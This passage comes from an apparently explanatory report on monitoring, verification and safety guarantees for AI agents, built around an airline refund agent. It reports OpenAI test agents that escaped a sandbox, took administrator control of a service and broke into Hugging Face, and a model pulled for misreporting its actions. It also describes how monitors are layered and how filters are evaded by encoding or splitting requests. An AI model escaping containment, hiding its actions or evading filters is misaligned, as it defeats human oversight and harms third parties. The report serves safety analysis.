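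This deals with one of the airline's problems, which is how to treat evidence about an old version after an update. The FDA approves the test and the pass mark before anyone knows the new version's results, so the company can't lower the standard to fit them.

Before the trial of IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image, its developers and the FDA agreed on a pass mark. The program had to detect more than 85% of the patients with disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) reported 87.2% and 90.7%, though the developer's founder led the study. The program also uses a form of selective prediction. It can reject an image as too poor to assess, and it gave a result for 96.1% of patients.

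Confidence scores have also worked well in a large trial. In Sweden's MASAI study, a program scored mammograms for cancer risk. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but in the study only the highest-risk ones had two readers, and the rest had one. Among about 106,000 women, screening with the program found 29% more cancers than standard screening, with 44% fewer readings and a similar rate of false alarms.

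Other tools have done much worse in independent tests. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) examined a program that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its supplier, the hospital records software company Epic, had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the program's AUROC at the University of Michigan's hospitals was 0.63. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

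Local testing can find such problems, but many hospitals don't do it. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 61% of American hospitals using predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias. Manufacturers provide less evidence. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices and found that only 9% included a prospective study for surveillance after release. Some companies may monitor their devices without saying so there, but then doctors can't use the results.

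FDA guidance encourages companies to plan how they will monitor performance, but it is not binding. Manufacturers do have to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. Reporting depends on somebody connecting an event with a device, so a program that misses slightly more cancers each year may never be reported.

### What AI companies run in production

Companies that sell language models already use all four families of technique, but most published results come from those companies. The clearest independent evidence is for checking output formats. In 2024 OpenAI claimed that its constrained decoding matched the required schema in 100% of its own tests. JSONSchemaBench later tested six such systems, including OpenAI's, on thousands of schemas from real software, and the best supported about twice as many schemas as the worst. A company should test its own schemas before relying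 on the advertised figure.

Evidence for content checks is weaker, because most of the good results for safety classifiers come from their own developers. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), an outside survey of AI developers, lists monitoring and access control as current practices for limiting misuse after release.

Testing before release sometimes stops a product. OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it did so because, in internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes continued a task without asking for permission it needed.

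But tests can miss important failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees limited access to a model designed to work for long periods. This staged release exposed failures that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

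### Alerts before the Hugging Face intrusion

The most detailed public record of safeguards failing at an AI company is of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit security weaknesses. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents tried to find the answers online instead of solving the problems as intended.

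OpenAI had left out its usual classifiers, instructions and automatic review of risky actions because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It relied mainly on an isolated test environment, limits on network access and security alerts. The agents still needed software packages, so they had access to a shared internal service that supplied them, and faults in that service gave them a route to the internet.

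| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents used the shared service to exchange messages and reach the internet | An internal team observed some of this around 26 May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network | Staff traced it to the security test but advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the service fail, and monitoring raised another alert | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control, took the service offline and tightened access |
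| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None until 19 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Monitoring detected unusual account activity | Staff investigated and stopped the tests |
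| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the intrusion | OpenAI told Hugging Face |

OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the agents regained internet access and six days after the intrusion ended. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords or similar credentials, and copied four private collections of code.

The delay occurred even though a monitor had raised a correct alert on 27 June, because staff let the test continue. After the second alert, they fixed the weakness they had found, but the agents found another within days. Incident managers hadn't realised how important the messages between agents were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several warnings that models were getting out of their test environments.

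Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish preventing faults from tolerating them and recovering after a failure. They suggest using recovery tools to detect near misses in systems where a failure would be unacceptable. The events of May and June were near misses of this kind. A rule requiring staff to stop the test after any unexplained internet access might have prevented the July intrusion.

OpenAI argues that its production safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software used in its coding product reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original level. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run that OpenAI tested. These results are encouraging, but the safeguards weren't running during the July events, so those events can't confirm the results.

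METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period included the intrusion but not the earlier alerts or the wait until 19 July, so the explanation for why staff didn't act sooner comes mainly from OpenAI.

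### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the shared package service from this research environment and at first blocked all outgoing network access. It moved the agents' code into stronger virtual machines and shut down the research model and the models derived from it. By November, OpenAI's policy was to train its most advanced models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also has teams of its own models continually try to escape.

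OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. It had previously concentrated on employees' use of coding agents, and its misbehaviour monitors weren't running in the July tests. They now cover all training and testing of its most capable models, and all internal deployments that use tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring. Small classifiers first check the model's activations, then another model reviews its recent reasoning and actions. An investigating agent can read the whole history of a flagged case. For sensitive work, a further stage compares that history with network records before alerting a person. These records may show a connection that the model's reasoning leaves out.

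According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers clear. This should find about 1 in 20 of the cases they miss, provided the next layer recognises them, and lets OpenAI estimate the classifiers' miss rate. The most advanced training runs and internal coding work skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewing model. That model usually checks at the end of each turn, so a long turn can delay a warning. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

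OpenAI expects staff to pause work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This reverses the approach in June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that the new controls add substantially to the cost of developing models.

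To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI expanded the monitors after studying this incident, so it is an easier test than a new incident would be. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, says that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay.

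A real event in September is better evidence. An OpenAI model in training used a mistake in the network settings to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The company then paused this kind of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened the barriers.

That is far faster than in July, but one detection isn't enough to estimate how often the monitors miss escapes, and they detected this one only after it happened. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*, a Russian-language news report, says that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also tested OpenAI's safety systems for three weeks and found several weaknesses.

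### Standards, laws and safety cases for language models

There is plenty of guidance for language-model products, but little of it sets minimum scores they must meet. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, includes monitoring after release. NIST's more recent work on monitoring deployed AI focuses on unsolved problems and doesn't set an acceptable miss rate.

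OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as one influence on the company's approach to risk. Under ISO 42001, a company has to assign responsibilities, assess risks and review its own performance. A certificate shows that an auditor examined these processes, but it doesn't show how often the company's agent makes harmful decisions.

The EU AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used for hiring or assessing creditworthiness. Providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions, and collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. They must also report serious incidents. The Act leaves the exact figures to technical standards, and delays in writing those standards were one reason the EU postponed the duties in 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December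 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Some AI companies are also adopting the safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of those used in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

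The guidelines partly address Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI developers write safety cases only when a model is finished. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists proposed measures including tamper-proof records of what agents do, alerts that can automatically pause a training run, and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is in a test before training has to stop. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model, so they wouldn't help an airline justify using its refund agent.

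OpenAI said by November that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. Its own staff carry out these reviews, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. An outside standard may follow, since thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for advanced AI by early 2027.

### How mature is each technique?

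The table judges each technique against the four tests, using published evidence. "All four" means the technique is in routine use and has field results, a standard with acceptance criteria, and independent replication. The judgements are approximate, and the strongest ones mostly concern narrow systems whose errors engineers understand well.

| Technique | Aviation | Road vehicles | Medical devices | Language-model products |
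|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural validation | All four for conventional software; European specifications for machine learning proposed in 2025 | Routine use and good field results for some driverless taxis; partial independent checking; no common pass mark | Routine use, with pass marks for individual devices; few field results, and some poor independent ones | Routine use; mostly developers' own results; no common pass mark |
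| Runtime verification | Routine use and field results for Auto GCAS; ASTM F3269 covers design but not failure rates | All four for emergency braking; few separate results for driverless cars | Little published evidence of use | In use at major developers; few field results, little independent testing and no pass mark |
| Confidence scoring | All four for satellite navigation; little evidence for learned systems | Used in perception software; few separate field results | Used in some screening; strong results from a large trial | Used in some monitoring; independent tests often find poor calibration; no pass mark |
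| Output validation | Routine use in conventional systems; little evidence for learned systems | Used to check planned movements; few separate field results | Image-quality checks and review by doctors; results vary by device | Routine use; independent tests of format checks; weaker evidence for content |

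## Why does passing every check not guarantee a safe outcome?

The agent refunded order A twice, and the airline lost the second payment. The monitor correctly allowed both payments because the 24-hour rule doesn't limit how many refunds one approval can cover.

A check compares a record of what a system did with a written requirement. For a pass to mean that nobody comes to harm, the requirement has to cover the harm, the record has to be accurate, and people have to react as the engineers expected. These conditions have to continue to hold while the system is in use, even if someone is trying to get around the checks.

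### Harms that no rule mentions

Capping the total refunds for an order at its fare would have stopped the second payment, but the airline can't add a rule for a harm nobody has thought of. Suppose a company buys a ticket for an employee, who cancels the trip and asks for the refund on a personal card. Staff have approved the refund, the amount equals the fare, and the form matches the booking record. If no rule requires refunds to go to whoever paid for the ticket, the money goes to the employee instead of the company.

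One method for finding such omissions is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For each action a system can perform, engineers ask what would happen if the system failed to perform it, performed it when it shouldn't, performed it at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late. For refunds, this might reveal that none of the airline's rules covers a payment that arrives too late for a stranded passenger to book a room.

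Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to a face recognition system used in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. But no analysis of this kind can show that it has found every hazard.

### Turning a policy into logic

Once the airline has thought of a harm, someone has to write a rule against it in a form that a program can check. Language models can do this, but the best-known figures on how well they do it are old and come from Planetarium, the 2024 benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite.

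*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested translation from English into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes a problem by its objects, starting state and goal. Because the same problem can be written correctly in many ways, the researchers converted each translation into a graph of objects and facts, filled in any facts that the goal implied, and checked whether the graph had the same structure as that of a known correct translation.

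Of the translations by OpenAI's GPT-4o, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a problem that a planning program could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. For about 70% of GPT-4o's translations, a planning program would therefore have produced a plan that solved a different problem from the user's. The highest share of correct translations, 34.2%, came from a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that the researchers had trained on the task. Many of the errors were small. For instance, models often assigned types to objects when the rules they had been given didn't use types.

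Newer models do much better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave models 60 Planetarium problems and up to three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 got 93% right without a worked example and 98% with one, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 got 100% either way. These problems were small, averaging about 18 facts, whereas fewer than 3% of all Planetarium problems have 20 or fewer. But the smaller and older GPT-4.1 mini got only 27% to 42% on the same problems, so easier problems can't explain most of the improvement.

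Rosa and colleagues also tested harder problems involving time and quantities. Between 93% and 100% of the two newer models' translations passed every automatic check, but only 7% to 25% exactly matched the reference translation. An exact match is a strict test, so the true accuracy could be much higher. One check used a language model to judge whether each translation was faithful to the English. The researchers reviewed 24 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 13. In that sample, three of the 12 translations that had passed this check were wrong.

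Translating English into temporal logic, the language of the 24-hour rule, is still error-prone. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 formulas and wrote each one four ways in English. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68% to 69% correctly, and GPT-5.5 translated 63% to 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Randomly generated formulas are probably stranger than most company policies, but the two models still scored only 69% to 76% on an older set of simpler patterns. Opus 4.7 scored 48% on instructions for a robot.

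Some of the translation errors came from unclear English. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the sentences that no model had translated correctly and ended up rewording 29% of all the paraphrases, which raised average accuracy by about 10 percentage points. An airline's policy may be just as unclear, and then even a perfect translator can't determine what the airline meant.

A common mistake is to reverse an "if". *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that models often did this with one of its requirements, although GPT-5.2 scored 83% to 93% overall, depending on how many attempts counted. Suppose the policy is "pay a refund only if staff have approved it". The right formula and its reverse are:

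- refund(x) → approved(x)
- approved(x) → refund(x)

If the agent pays a refund that nobody approved, it violates the first formula but not the second, because the left side of the second is false. A monitor would run either formula without an error message.

The airline can catch this kind of mistake by running each new rule on a few short traces with known verdicts, including an unapproved refund. Bayat and colleagues use a different safeguard. A program translates the formula back into English with fixed grammatical rules, and the user confirms that the result is what they meant. This is practical for a few dozen rules that the airline writes once.

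### When the facts or assumptions are wrong

A correct rule can still give the wrong result if the information it is given is wrong, as when a language model reads "Fine by me once she's sent the receipt" as an approval. A rule may also depend on an assumption about how people will react.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The software responded to the readings as its designers had specified. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, but the crews faced several alarms at once and couldn't regain control. Bloomfield and Rushby list these crashes among failures that come largely from unexpected interactions between parts that each meet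 their requirements. They say such failures often happen because engineers define the system too narrowly and leave out the people and organisations around it.

The refund agent could fail in a similar way. Suppose it correctly tells a passenger to confirm a replacement flight by 6 p.m., but the passenger is in the air without internet access until 8 p.m. The message would pass every check, but the passenger would still lose the seat.

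People may also change how they use a system in response to it. If passengers learn that the agent pays small taxi claims without asking for a receipt, more of them will claim for taxis. The airline's June measurements could then become inaccurate even without a storm.

### When someone looks for the gaps

Some people will search for a request that gets past the checks. Suppose one unusual wording causes a harmful refund, and ordinary passengers use it once in a million requests. At the airline's volume, that is one harmful refund every 100 days. If somebody posts the wording online and 50 people a day copy it, the airline will pay 50 harmful refunds a day without any change to the agent. The bound from 3,000 clean requests does not apply here, because it holds only if future requests resemble past ones.

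An agent can also find gaps by itself while pursuing its task, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they used a package service to reach the internet. Forbidding one route may only lead such an agent to try another, so allowing access only through a few known routes is safer than listing forbidden ones.

### Harm from many acceptable actions

Actions that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose that, on the night of the storm, the agent tells 600 passengers within an hour that an airport hotel has free rooms. A checker compares each message with the hotel's record, which showed 40 free rooms at the start of the hour. All 600 messages match the record, so they pass, but 560 passengers find the hotel full.

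The airline could prevent this with a rule that counts how many passengers the agent has sent to each hotel, but it would have to anticipate the problem and apply the rule across all conversations. The same is true of a pattern of unfair treatment, such as asking passengers who write in poor English for more documents, because each request may be reasonable on its own.

### What undecidability does and doesn't rule out

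Some writers argue that mathematics rules out complete safety. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to almost any question about what programs do.

The argument works for refunds too. Imagine a perfect checker that can determine, for any program, whether it will ever pay an unapproved refund. Take any program P that has no access to payments, and write a new program Q that does the following:

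1. Run P.
2. If P stops, pay an unapproved refund.

Q pays the refund if and only if P stops. The perfect checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible, so no such checker can exist.

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this kind of argument to conclude that no general procedure can determine whether a superintelligent AI would harm people. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider lists incomputability as one of five limits on controlling very advanced AI. Haider argues that complete control is unattainable, where complete control means that people can fully predict an AI's actions and that the AI meets every safety requirement.

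The proof rules out only a checker that handles *every* program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. A checker can still be useful if it rejects every program it can't prove safe, even if some are harmless. Engineers can also choose a program that is easy to check, such as payment software that checks for approval immediately before each payment. And a monitor only needs to check the events so far in one run, which is usually a simple calculation.

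A language model with a fixed limit on output length always stops, so in principle somebody could test it on every possible input. In practice, a single model has far too many possible inputs to test, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different requests of 100 tokens each. Undecidability can matter again if an agent can write and run its own programs without limits on time or memory.

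### Why filters can miss harmful content

In 2023 David Glukhov and colleagues pointed out two ways a user could get around filters that try to detect dangerous requests or answers. The user could ask a model to encode its answer so that the filter can't recognise the content, or could divide a dangerous question into harmless ones, ask them separately and combine the answers.

In 2025, Sarah Ball and colleagues went further by proving, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that some language models have no efficient filter for dangerous prompts. The model can do more computing than the filter, so an attacker can hide a request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. The filter can't distinguish this puzzle from a harmless one. They also described a setting in which filtering the model's answers is computationally infeasible.

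They conclude that filters outside the model can't be enough to make it safe. But the proof shows only that such models exist. It doesn't show that a particular commercial model would solve these puzzles, or how often a real attacker would succeed. The result about weaker outside filters also doesn't cover a filter that has as much computing power as the model, or one that reads the model's activations.

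The result also has little bearing on payments. An attacker may be able to disguise a request to the refund agent, but the agent has to send the payment software a readable order number, amount and account. A check at that point can test those values without interpreting the conversation.

### The case for guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Such a guarantee needs three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification in the world model. The result could be a proof that harm never happens, or an upper limit on its probability.

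Passing every check does not guarantee a safe outcome, largely because tests can miss unsafe behaviour. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also train a model to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger, which is practically impossible to detect without knowing what it is. A model that can tell when it is being tested could also behave well only during tests.

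One argument compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The argument is that if advanced AI systems are at least as dangerous as bridges or aircraft, society should demand the same kind of understanding before relying on them.

A *supermartingale certificate* is one way to prove an upper limit on the probability that a system ever reaches a forbidden state. Engineers assign a number to every state of the system. The number must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every forbidden state, and must not increase on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching a forbidden state is then no higher than the number assigned to the starting state, because every run that reaches a forbidden state contributes at least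 1 to the average, and the average can't rise above its starting value.

The earlier example of the household robot and the stove shows how this works. Assign 0 to a safe finish, 0.125 to being away with the stove on, and 1 to breaking the rule. With the same probabilities as before for finishing safely, staying away and breaking the rule, the average after one step is:

0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.125

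The average hasn't increased, so the risk is at most 12.5%. Checking a certificate is often much easier than finding one, so an untrusted AI system could propose the numbers and a simple program could check them.

But the probabilities come from the world model. If the robot actually breaks the rule with probability 0.2 and finishes safely with probability 0.6, the average after one step rises to 0.225. The certificate is then invalid, and the true risk is 25%. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but the first uses probabilities that don't match the real robot.

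Dalrymple also set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme aims to have AI help people write world models and specifications, and to put a verified "gatekeeper" between an AI system and tasks such as running an energy network. ARIA also funds some of Alessandro Abate's work, including a project on supermartingale certificates. Abate co-wrote both *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and the study by Bayat and colleagues.

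That study partly supports the programme's aims. When a robot instruction had been correctly translated into a formula and the software supported it, the software produced a controller in 97% of cases, and every controller satisfied its formula. But Claude Opus 4.7 translated fewer than half of the instructions correctly.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Critics reply that nobody can write a good enough world model for most of the harms people care about. Physics, chemistry and biology don't provide a complete set of rules from which a program could derive what will happen to a person. Engineers would also need accurate data about the starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one group of proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports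 using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer to part of this problem. A world model can be deliberately pessimistic instead of predicting exactly what will happen, as long as it includes everything that could matter to the specification. For example, engineers don't need to predict where a worker will walk if they can assume a maximum walking speed and keep the baggage tractor far enough away.

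Pessimistic assumptions make a system less useful, though. The tractor had to brake when a worker was about 12 metres away, on the assumption that workers walk at no more than 1.5 metres per second. To allow for workers who sometimes run at 5 metres per second, the distance increases to 20 metres. At a busy gate, somebody is nearly always within 20 metres, so the tractor might hardly move.

The problem is worse for a refund agent. A pessimistic model of passengers would have to assume that someone could misunderstand any message and miss a flight as a result. Under that model, only an agent that never sends messages could meet the specification "no passenger is ever misled". The disagreement is therefore mainly about which tasks have a world model that is pessimistic enough to be true but still lets the system do its job. A tractor on a marked route probably has such a model, but nobody has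 shown that an open conversation does.

Supporters also expect AI to make formal methods much less laborious, because it is improving quickly at writing proofs and verified software. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that proofs take too much expert time, but it helps less with world models, because a proof checker can't detect that a model of the world is false.

Early attempts to have language models write the world models have had mixed results. *Agent2World* (2025) used 103 sets of planning rules described in English. When a language model wrote the rules directly, the text closely resembled the correct version, but less than half of it ran. Adding automatic checks and repairs improved the syntax much more than the usefulness of the rules. The approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* needs far richer models than these.

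Dantas and colleagues conclude that no system yet gives formally grounded safety guarantees for a language-model agent's whole task. They also found no approach that was at once sound, had full coverage, scaled to long tasks, captured the intended meaning and left the agent useful. These findings describe research in 2026 and don't prove that such a system is impossible.

### Settling for a narrower guarantee

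*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that existing methods can't provide a provable guarantee for systems with learned components. Modern networks are too large for current proof methods and usually lack a precise specification. Failures are also so easy to find that engineers can't plausibly claim a network has none.

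Bensalem and colleagues therefore propose provable *statistical* guarantees. Engineers would first analyse the whole system to see which errors by the learned component could cause harm, then bound the rate of those errors and calculate what this means for the whole system. The error rate is:

sum over all inputs x of (1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0) × (probability of x in use)

The second factor is the *operational profile*, which describes how often each input occurs. Suppose the agent issues a harmful refund for 0.1% of ordinary requests and 1.1% of those with half-used tickets. In June, when 10% of requests involve half-used tickets, the overall rate is:

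0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1.1% = 0.2%

This is the airline's figure of 1 in 500. In January, when half of the requests involve half-used tickets, the same calculation gives 0.6%, or 60 harmful refunds a day instead of 20, even though the agent handles each kind of request as well as before. A statistical guarantee is therefore possible for a stated mix of requests, but someone has to check that the mix still applies.

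The guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend don't depend on the mix of requests and need only weak assumptions about the AI. If the last guard is conventional software that limits refunds to the fare, the limit holds in both June and January, no matter how badly the agent performs.

This avoids having to prove anything about a language model, but the guard still needs a well-defined requirement, so it can't stop a harm that no rule covers. The airline can only try to remedy such a harm afterwards, which isn't enough if the harm is irreversible.

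### Where a strong guarantee is defensible

A strong guarantee is most credible when engineers can define the bad event exactly, every route to it passes through software they control, and they need few assumptions about the outside world. Some conventional software meets these conditions. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, follows its specification. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years.

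The seL4 proof still depends on its assumptions, one of which is that the hardware works correctly. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two kinds of attack that read private data by timing a processor's operations. A proof about software can't rule out such attacks if its model of the processor leaves out timing.

Parts of some AI systems are just as suitable for proof. Constrained decoding can guarantee the format of an output, and Lean can guarantee that a theorem follows from its stated assumptions. Engineers can also guarantee that a slow machine on a closed route will stop in time, provided its brakes work, its sensors detect people and nobody moves faster than the assumed limit.

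For the refund agent, the best candidate for proof is the payment software. The airline could prove that the software never refunds more than an order's fare in total and only pays the card that bought the ticket. For this to work, every payment would have to go through the software, and its record of fares, cards and earlier refunds would have to be correct. These two rules would prevent the second refund of order A and the payment to the employee's personal card, whatever the agent wrote or a fraudster asked for. They would still allow the $640 refund for the half-used Lisbon ticket, because it doesn't exceed the fare and goes back to the right card.
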